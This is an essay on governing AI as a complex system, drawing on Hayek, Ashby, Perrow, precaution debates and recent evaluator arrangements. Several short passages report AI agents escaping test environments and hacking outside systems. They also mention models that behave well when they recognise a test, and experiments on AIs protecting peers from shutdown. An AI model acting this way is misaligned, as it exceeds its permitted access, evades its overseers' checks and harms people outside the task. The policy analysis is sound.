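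The evidence is weakest on whether AIs far more capable than people would restrain one another for our benefit. Hanson's argument from law and Yudkowsky's argument from coordination both extrapolate a long way from present systems. The experiments on peer-preservation are a reason to doubt that AIs would restrain one another, but the models tested were ones that people can still shut down.

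## Can regulators know enough to govern a complex system?

Anyone who checks on AI companies from outside has to know something about what they are checking. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) warned that people who try to steer complex systems know less than they think. He blamed the accelerating inflation of the time on policies that most economists had recommended.

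Hayek thought lasting unemployment arose because workers were making a different mix of goods from the one people wanted to buy, and distorted prices and wages kept the mismatch in place. Nobody could measure the mismatch, because nobody knew which prices would remove it. Economists could measure total spending and had noticed that employment tends to rise with it, so they treated it as the cause that mattered. Governments therefore tried to secure full employment by keeping spending high. AI regulators face a similar temptation to rely on training compute, because it is much easier to measure than danger.

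Hayek thought that collecting more statistics would not have helped. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from averages, without following each molecule. In an economy, the result also depends on how particular people and firms are connected, which averages leave out. Hayek compared the economist to someone watching a ball game between well-matched teams. The spectator can tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect, but could predict the result only by knowing the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles.

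Hayek was less cautious about his own theory. He called it the correct explanation of unemployment while admitting that nobody could test it with the usual statistics. He also predicted that high unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating, a pattern prediction definite enough to base policy on. American and British unemployment rose sharply in the early 1980s, when central banks brought inflation down, though economists with other theories had expected that too.

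Hayek ended the lecture by advising people to cultivate society as a gardener tends plants, instead of shaping it as a craftsman shapes an object. Gardeners put up fences, pull weeds and remove diseased plants without knowing how each plant will grow, so the image is compatible with some regulation, even though opponents of regulation like it. Hayek was attacking the belief that science lets people shape society "entirely to our liking". A government needs something like that belief to plan the future of the AI industry, but not to require a test before a model's release.

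### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby put a limit on regulators in mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose that a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 responses. Ashby assumed that if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for at most one disturbance, so the three responses together can produce it for at most three. The same is true of every other outcome, so the number of distinct outcomes is at least

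12 / 3 = 4

A regulator using the best possible strategy might get outcome W from disturbances 1 to 3, X from 4 to 6, Y from 7 to 9, and Z from 10 to 12. If only W is acceptable, the regulator fails against nine of the twelve disturbances.

One solution is to add responses. With 12 suitable responses, the regulator can bring about W every time. An agency that can only fine an AI company or ban its product might gain the power to order a repair, restrict one function or slow a release. But each new power makes the law more complicated, and Ruhl warns that rushed reform after a disaster can produce badly adapted rules.

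The alternative is to let fewer disturbances through. If a barrier keeps out nine of the twelve, three responses are enough for the rest. For example, a hospital that keeps its AI system off the public internet doesn't need a separate plan for every attack that could arrive that way.

Ashby's law counts only disturbances that need different responses, so a regulator doesn't need as many responses as there are ways for AI to fail. If switching off a machine is acceptable whatever has gone wrong, that one response covers every fault. The law also applies to companies. A developer that can only withdraw a model or leave it running has two responses, and it doesn't gain more when a government leaves regulation to it.

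### Cybersyn

In 1971 the Chilean government tried to increase its range of responses with computers. President Salvador Allende was nationalizing companies faster than officials could learn to run them. One official, Fernando Flores, invited the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who based much of his theory of management on Ashby's law. The historian Eden Medina describes the resulting project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

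Factories were to send figures on output, raw materials and absenteeism to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. A program there searched the figures for unusual changes. It alerted the factory's managers to any it found, and alerted their superiors only if the managers did not solve the problem within a set time. Beer therefore combined both ways out of Ashby's limit. Faster information would give the government more ways to respond, and the managers would deal with most disturbances before they reached the government.

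Cybersyn never went into full operation. Its control room remained a prototype, figures often arrived too late to be useful, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. It is therefore poor evidence for or against planning by computer.

Its clearest success came during a strike by truck owners in October 1972. Officials used the telex network to learn where goods were running short and which trucks and roads were available, then redirected the trucks they still had. This was local knowledge, like what Hayek's shipper knows about empty holds, and it reached Santiago because people could message each other quickly. The software meant to analyze the economy contributed little.

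### Acting without a forecast

A dog can catch a frisbee without calculating its path. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England economists, explains that the dog runs at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. People do the same. The catcher does not need to know the wind speed or the spin, because both affect the angle, and the catcher corrects for any change in it.

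Ashby pointed out that a regulator that responds to errors has to let some error occur first. That is acceptable for a dog that starts off in slightly the wrong direction, but less so where the first error may be a disaster.

Governments have several tools that work without a forecast. One is the circuit breaker, like the trading halt that interrupted the flash crash. It gives people time to respond but does not determine what happens afterwards. On 13 March 2020, a 10 percent fall in Indian share prices triggered a 45-minute halt. Prices then recovered, and the main indices closed about 4 percent up. Ten days later the same rule halted trading again, but prices then fell further and closed about 13 percent down.

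A circuit breaker also needs a signal that everyone can measure at once, such as the price in a stock market. AI has no single equivalent. A company could automatically suspend an agent that tries to reach forbidden computers or copy its own files, but a model that gives subtly bad medical advice may not trigger any alarm. A sudden halt may also do harm, for example if the AI is controlling a power grid.

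Firebreaks limit how far a failure can spread, wherever it starts. Suppose 100 AI systems are all connected, and a fault in one can reach every other. If engineers divide them into ten isolated groups of ten, a fault can reach only ten systems. But this also cuts the number of possible direct links from 4,950 to 450, a loss of about 91 percent, and those links might have been useful. Firebreaks also don't remove a flaw that the groups share. If all 100 systems run on the same model and it has a hidden weakness, an attacker can exploit that weakness in each group separately.

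Product liability leaves it to the company to forecast the harm its product might do, and the company usually knows more about the product than an official does. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues describe product liability as a healthy negative feedback loop and advise governments never to give AI companies a general shield from it. They argue that courts can work out the limits case by case as the technology develops. Writing in 2024, they thought no such liability existed for AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to go ahead, which fits their view of how courts adapt.

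Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. Unless the law also requires insurance or precautions, the company has a financial reason to take only about a tenth of the expected damage into account.

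### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros argue that complex systems call for simple rules. Their example is the capital that banks must hold, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4. Its leverage ratio, the simple measure, is 4 percent. If the bank uses its own models to judge its assets so safe that only 30 of the 100 count, its risk-weighted ratio is 4/30, or about 13 percent, and the bank looks much stronger.

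International banking rules came to rely on the more complicated measure. The first agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five risk classes. By 2010 the rules filled 616 pages, and a large bank might need several million calculations to apply them.

Haldane and Madouros compared the two measures for about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors'. The failed banks' leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

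Their explanation is overfitting. A model with many adjustable numbers can match past data closely by treating accidents as lasting patterns, and it then predicts badly. When they tried to predict the failure of American banks from random samples of 100, a model with five indicators did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and even worse than assuming every bank had the same risk. With samples of 1,000, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

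Their evidence is mixed. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. This may be because small banks' risks are easier to model, or because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio and had responded by buying riskier assets. A reply on the economics site VoxEU defends risk-weighting by comparing it to seawalls, which cost more the higher they are, so it makes sense to match their height to the danger. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, reaches a more limited conclusion than the speech, finding that simple methods sometimes do better, especially when data are scarce.

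Simple rules can also be strict. The 2010 agreement set a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent, but Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis. They also suggested taxing complexity and separating ordinary banking from investment banking. They wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, with more freedom to use their judgement.

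Data on AI disasters are much scarcer than data on bank failures, so a detailed scoring system for AI risks would probably overfit. A duty to report serious incidents within a few days, or to keep a working way to shut a system down, depends much less on past data. But AI regulators lack the experience that Haldane and Madouros wanted supervisors to have, because nobody has supervised this technology for long.

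### The Indian proposal

Sanyal and colleagues turned similar ideas into a plan for AI in their paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council in January 2024. They propose five principles:

1. **Guardrails and partitions.** Developers set technical limits on what each system may do, and keep systems apart so that a failure in one does not spread.
2. **Overrides and chokepoints.** People can stop a system that behaves erratically, and several qualified people must approve any high-risk action.
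3. **Transparency.** Developers publish core algorithms under open licences, describe their training data and known limits in factsheets, and submit to regular audits.
4. **Accountability.** The law settles in advance who is liable for malfunctions, and companies report incidents in a standard form.
5. **A specialist regulator.** An expert agency monitors AI systems, adjusts the rules quickly and keeps a national register of algorithms.

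They support this plan with an analogy to financial markets, which are also complex but are regulated. Audits and disclosure make companies easier to inspect, circuit breakers help stop falling prices from triggering more selling, and limits on borrowing restrain speculation. Bankruptcy law removes companies that cannot survive, and directors are personally responsible for some of what their companies do.

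The analogy shows that a government can regulate a system whose behaviour it can't predict. But Sanyal and colleagues call this kind of regulation effective "across decades of turmoil" without discussing the 2008 financial crisis, which happened even though banks had auditors, regulators and capital rules. They acknowledge that markets have nothing like an AI that improves itself. They also want partitions around every AI system, whatever its apparent risk. The example of the 100 systems suggests how expensive that could be, and a spelling checker hardly needs the same isolation as a system that controls a dam.

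They are also inconsistent about prediction. They reject the European Union's practice of sorting AI systems by risk because a harmless system may become dangerous in a new setting. Yet their own plan requires several people to approve "high-risk" actions, which someone must first identify, and elsewhere in the paper they suggest classifying sectors and apps by risk level. Their plan could still be useful, since a rough judgement of risk may be good enough, but their complaint about Europe applies partly to them.

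India has not followed the plan as a whole. In March 2024 its technology ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped that demand two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. In November 2025 the ministry published national guidelines that rely mostly on existing laws and regulators, with a new group to coordinate them. The guidelines list "innovation over restraint" among their principles, but they also call for a national database of AI incidents, which resembles the register of unexpected events that Sanyal and colleagues wanted. Many other people had proposed such databases, so the similarity does not prove that the paper influenced the guidelines.

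### Other proposals that start from complexity

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Michal Shur-Ofry and the mathematician Reuven Cohen put more weight on timing. They recommend that regulators act early and on a large scale, keep adapting their rules, and accept incomplete evidence when a harm could spread fast. A peer-reviewed version followed under the title *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*.

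Their main argument is that the damage from delay can multiply if a harm spreads from system to system, while the cost of a precaution often just adds up. Suppose a fault does 100 units of damage at first and the damage doubles every month, while a precaution costs 500 units a month. After a year, the damage has reached 409,600 units and the precaution has cost 6,000. Even if only one warning in ten is genuine, the expected damage is 40,960 units, so acting early is much cheaper.

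After six months, however, the damage would be only 6,400. If one warning in ten is genuine, the expected damage is 640, while the precaution has cost 3,000, so waiting is cheaper if the harm would stop spreading by then. The case for acting early therefore depends on how long the harm would keep growing, which may be hard to know. The losses from a precaution can also compound, for example if a rule holds back a technology that helps scientists make further discoveries. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to work out such thresholds for particular cases.

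Kolt and colleagues' advice conflicts with the Indian plan on human control. Sanyal and colleagues want several people to approve dangerous actions, whereas Kolt and colleagues doubt that human oversight can keep up with a fast tool used in many places, and expect regulators to need automated checks. Each can be right about different actions, since people have time to approve opening a floodgate but not each of a million trades.

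Kolt and colleagues also prefer flexible standards to detailed rules, because lawmakers cannot list every possible failure. But under flexible standards, companies may not know what officials will object to, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. A rule that is easy to change may also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Kolt and colleagues list the president's power to revoke Biden's AI order as one of the order's means of adaptation, but Trump used that power to keep a campaign promise.

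LaForge and colleagues are more worried about concentrated power. The group of 18 includes Robert Axelrod, known for his research on cooperation, and Simon Levin, who helped to work out how delay limits the strength of a correction. They propose national and regional computing centres for researchers and start-ups, a public research effort on the scale of the physics laboratory CERN, hotlines between rival governments, and a scientific observatory to track AI risks around the world. They also warn that policymakers may panic about a new ability and write rules that lock in a more dangerous form of the technology, which is a reason not to act too early.

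Hugo Roger Paz, an Argentine engineering researcher, published two papers on the subject in December 2025. One of them, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that governments should treat each rule as an experiment. Before enacting it, they would simulate how companies might respond, looking for side effects such as a firm splitting one regulated product into several unregulated ones. The simulation would only have to show that the rule allows this, not predict which company will do it.

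Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, draws on research into why engineering students drop out. A student who fails one required course may have to postpone all the courses that depend on it, so a small setback can grow into a failure that no single course explains. Paz concludes that universities should examine how their courses depend on each other as well as which students are at risk, and that AI regulators should likewise study how systems and companies depend on each other. He also advises judging a decision only by what people could have known when they made it.

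Paz's evidence supports this advice better for universities than for AI. He calls the similarity between the two "formal" because both have feedback, adaptation and other traits of complex systems. But an ecosystem and a stock market share those traits too, and nobody would regulate them the same way. Universities can also observe successive groups of students, while regulators, as Paz concedes, have no comparable record for frontier AI.

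Someone can accept the same description of AI without supporting a large programme of regulation. *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic* (Howell, 2024), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also criticizes European and American rules for covering only risks that officials have already identified. Howell calls for "regulatory humility" and more discussion of how society will handle surprises, but proposes no new agency or safeguards.

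### What the science adds

Much of this advice makes sense without any knowledge of complex systems. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. People support public computing centres mainly because they want to spread the benefits of AI more widely.

| Recommendation | What complexity research adds | The case without it |
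|---|---|---|
| Partitions between systems | A good deal: it explains how connections can make reliable parts unstable together | Engineers already isolate critical equipment |
| Automatic halts | A good deal: they interrupt positive feedback faster than people can | Some machines need an emergency stop anyway |
| Acting early on incomplete evidence | A good deal, but only for harms that spread or multiply | Ordinary caution about serious harm |
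| Simulating rules before adopting them | Some: models can reveal how companies might adapt | Officials already consult companies and run trials |
| Prompt incident reports | Some: corrections based on old information can overshoot | Aviation and medicine already use them |
| Audits and liability | Little | Long-standing practice in finance and product safety |
| A specialist regulator | Little: it does not show whether one agency is better than several | Expertise and clear responsibility |
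| Public computing centres | Little beyond the theory of lock-in | Fairness, competition and research |

Complexity research contributes most to understanding how quickly failures happen and how far they spread. It helps much less with deciding who should regulate or how to share the benefits, which are largely questions of politics and values.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the facts about how a frontier model works are held within a single company, unlike the scattered facts that Hayek's planners would need. An outsider can learn a great deal if the company lets them in, as two companies did in late 2026.

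In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the six to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

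In a report on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with research, and said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. So a small group of outsiders can learn enough about a frontier developer to correct the developer's own account, which makes the knowledge problem much less serious in AI regulation than in a planned economy.

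But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust. The obstacle here is secrecy, since Anthropic had the evidence in writing and decided who could see it, whereas Hayek's shipper could not have put everything he knew into a report. A law could give a regulator access to evidence like Anthropic's without making it public.

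The comparison with bank examiners also shows that access is of limited use if the people who have it do not want to upset the companies they examine. Before 2008, American regulators had staff inside the largest banks, with legal powers that METR lacks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up.

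Evaluators inside a developer also learn much less about how other people use its models. A hospital, a bank and a school may all build on the same model and run into different problems. Knowledge of those problems is scattered in the way Hayek described. Incident reports, customer complaints and lawsuits can gather some of it, and regulators who already know hospitals or banks may understand it better than a new AI agency would.

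Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, without waiting for the company to offer it. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a risk to society as a whole.

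The first major use of these powers may be a response to something that has already gone wrong. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission could ask how the companies contain their models without having predicted these escapes. However, The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could know that a test was dangerous and still have no power under the Act to stop it.

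## What follows from unpredictability when harm cannot be undone?

Investigating an AI agent's escape afterwards is most useful if people can still repair the damage. Whether unpredictability is a reason to wait or to set rules in advance therefore depends on how hard mistakes are to correct. Society can try things and fix what goes wrong when the fixes are easy, but if a mistake might be permanent, people have to avoid it before they know how likely it is.

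### The car in 1908

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. The harms are now obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

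Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His signs of an inflexible technology included long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure.

AI has some of these signs, since data centres are large, expensive and specialized. But a company can quickly replace a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. It loses that ability if it has published the model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy.

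Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. A developer cannot spend everything on finding errors, so it needs at least a rough forecast of how bad they will be. Croy therefore recommends only that some of the options under development be easy to correct. This is a fair limit on Collingridge's advice, but some comparisons require little foresight. For example, a developer can withdraw a model more easily before publishing its weights than afterwards, and we can know this without predicting how people will use the model.

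### Who has to prove what?

*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), by the Extropian philosopher Max More, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. They have to count the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harm. He wants people to learn by acting, and then "weed as necessary". Kevin Kelly discussed the principle on his blog, The Technium, and added that leaving things as they are has hidden downsides too.

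More's principle is compatible with permissionless innovation, but he accepts restrictions in proportion to a harm that is both severe and reasonably likely. He gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. A catastrophe caused by a future AI system would be irreversible but is so far hypothetical, and More does not explain which consideration should then prevail.

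Strong versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote that people who propose an activity that threatens health or the environment should bear that burden. Governments had agreed on a milder version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

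In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle would forbid everything, including inaction, because every choice creates some risk. If a government blocks nuclear power to prevent accidents, for example, people may breathe more coal smoke. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved. Sunstein thinks people overlook such victims partly because they mind losses more than missed gains.

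His objection also applies to More's rule. If every choice carries risks, neither side should win merely because the other has not proved its case.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) avoid much of this objection by limiting precaution to the risk of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. The group, which includes the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do mainly local damage. But they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

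Genetically modified crops show how much the argument depends on what counts as a possible ruin. By Taleb and colleagues' own figures, almost 90 percent of American corn was already genetically modified in 2014. Two years later, the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that evidence of ruin always comes too late. That is true, but it is true of anything new that spreads, so they still need a standard for deciding which fears are plausible.

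Where ruin is possible, the unreliability of forecasts is a reason for more caution, although opponents of regulation often cite it as a reason not to act. The less people trust a forecast, the wider the range of outcomes they have to consider, including the worst ones.

### One bet that can be repaired and one that cannot

Suppose a product each year brings a gain of 1 and has a 5 percent chance of causing damage that costs 10 to repair. The expected damage is 0.5 a year, less than the gain, so the product is worth accepting. Over 50 years, the expected gain is 50 and the expected damage is 25, and the chance of an overall loss is only about 4 percent. After a bad year, society can repair the damage and carry on.

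Now suppose that each year brings a 2 percent chance of ruin, after which there are no more years. The chance of surviving 50 years is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Raising the yearly gain from 1 to 100 makes life better for the survivors, but the chance of survival stays at 36 percent. People might accept this bet every year because the risk seems small compared with that year's gain.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. This holds if the risk stays constant, but not if people learn to reduce it fast enough. If the risk starts at 2 percent and halves every year, the chance of never being ruined is about 96 percent.

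They also treat ruin as infinitely bad, so no finite gain can justify any chance of it. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Suppose that society already faces a 2 percent yearly risk of ruin from these, and that AI cuts this to 1 percent but adds a risk of its own. If the added risk is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of surviving 50 years rises from 36 to 47 percent. If it is 2 percent a year, the chance falls to 22 percent. Avoiding ruin can therefore be a reason to adopt a technology or to reject it, and nobody has reliable figures for AI.

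### What is it worth to wait?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. They showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own if people expect to learn more later.

Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose that publication would bring benefits worth 100, but there is a 30 percent chance that the model has a dangerous use that would cost 300. Publishing now has an expected value of

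100 − 0.3 × 300 = 10

Suppose instead that the developer first runs the model on its own servers for a year, where it can stop any misuse, and learns whether the danger is real. It then publishes only if the model is safe, which has an expected value of

0.7 × 100 = 70

Waiting is better unless people lose more than 60 from a year's delay. But if nobody would learn anything during the year, people would bear the losses from waiting and gain nothing. A pause is therefore much easier to defend if researchers use it to run tests or repair weaknesses.

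"Learning by acting" can mean opposite things. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) uses "act, then learn" for cutting emissions before scientists know how bad climate change will be. For More, acting means using the new technology.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein points out that all lost time is lost for good. A patient who dies before a drarrives gains nothing from its later approval, and a country that gives up a technological lead may never regain it. But a government can usually lift a restriction once it learns the restriction was a mistake, whereas it cannot reverse an extinction.

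In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein does support special precautions against irreversible and catastrophic harms. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he wants them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. As with insurance, they still have to judge what the option is worth.

Winter and Bullock apply this idea to AI. They want governments to hire experts, gather information and give agencies flexible powers now, and to avoid strict rules until the need is clear. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for an emergency will be unprepared. They also warn that early rules become outdated. Congress regulated digital home recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of that law obsolete.

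Winter and Bullock's plan lets officials regulate later, but they may not be able to undo harm that occurs before then. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model before officials see the need for a rule, even an expert agency can only limit the damage. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough if severe risks appear, so their plan relies on officials recognizing those risks in time.

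### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply.

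Perrow blamed a combination of two features. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely causes an immediate crisis in another. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow expected small faults to combine eventually in a way nobody had planned for.

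These features also require conflicting kinds of management. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and rehearsed procedures because there is no time to consult. Perrow thought no organization could fully meet both needs, so neither decentralization nor a stronger central authority would make systems with both features safe. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power but keep air travel and chemical plants and make them safer.

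Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, they found a strict hierarchy that loosened when work became intense. Decisions then passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could halt flight operations. Crews trained constantly and reported small errors. This suggests an organization can combine central and local control better than Perrow thought.

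The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses, including one in 1979 when software for an exercise made warning computers show a Soviet missile attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. But officers recognized the false alarm before anyone launched a missile, so the incident also shows safeguards working. Critics add that Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to test.

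Others have applied both theories to AI. Matthijs Maas, in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), argued that AI systems are prone to the kind of accident Perrow described. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2018), argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organization.

Which theory fits depends partly on how people use AI. Coupling is loose when a doctor has time to check an AI system's advice before treating a patient, but it is tight when thousands of agents respond to each other within seconds, and better staff training will help less in that case. AI developers also lack some of the carrier crews' advantages. The crews practise the same operations thousands of times and face no commercial pressure to skip drills, whereas AI companies compete to release new models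 every few months.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting AI's harms to be manageable. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

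In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, to "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would rely mainly on spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff to stop the fraud. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. Some of these rules would apply before any harm occurs, but they don't require officials to forecast a particular disaster. Nonproliferation, they argue, would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one weakness could affect everyone.

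In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out the impact. But astronomers can measure an asteroid without making an impact more likely, whereas AI developers learn about more powerful systems partly by building them, which could add to the risk.

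The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's argument a year later in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that Thompson agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but disagreed about safety. He thought AI's unexpected abilities make it abnormal and may justify keeping some products off the market. They answer that such restrictions burden companies for what criminals might do and can expand with each new model. For example, the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

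*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further, expecting that an AI much more capable than people would leave no chance to learn from the first serious failure, so resilience would come too late.

### The facts in dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on small failures giving warning of large ones. They argue that organizations will try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and that a system that misreads instructions will fail early. This is plausible for systems that make obvious mistakes, but less reassuring for a system that behaves well because it recognizes a test, as some recent models appear able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out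 that developers can examine a model's internal workings. Researchers could test how well such examination works by hiding bad behaviour in models and measuring how often independent examiners find it.

It also matters whether AI can do serious harm before organizations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to come from deployment, so they regard the speed of AI research as less important. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems without any customer's involvement. These incidents show that slow adoption does not fully protect against harm, although the damage was limited and so they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

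Slow adoption can even make misuse more dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that attackers do not have to reorganize a company before using AI. Their answer is that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. But hospitals, schools and small government agencies tend to adopt new tools slowly, and a repair does little good if the people who run a system never install it, as with the PHP flaws.

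The value of restrictions depends on how much time they give defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, and conclude that governments should use that time to build resilience. Even a few months can be valuable, since the PHP team needed about ten weeks after the August reports to prepare its main fix. A delay of that length would help defenders already working on a fix, but would do little for a hospital with no plan to install it.
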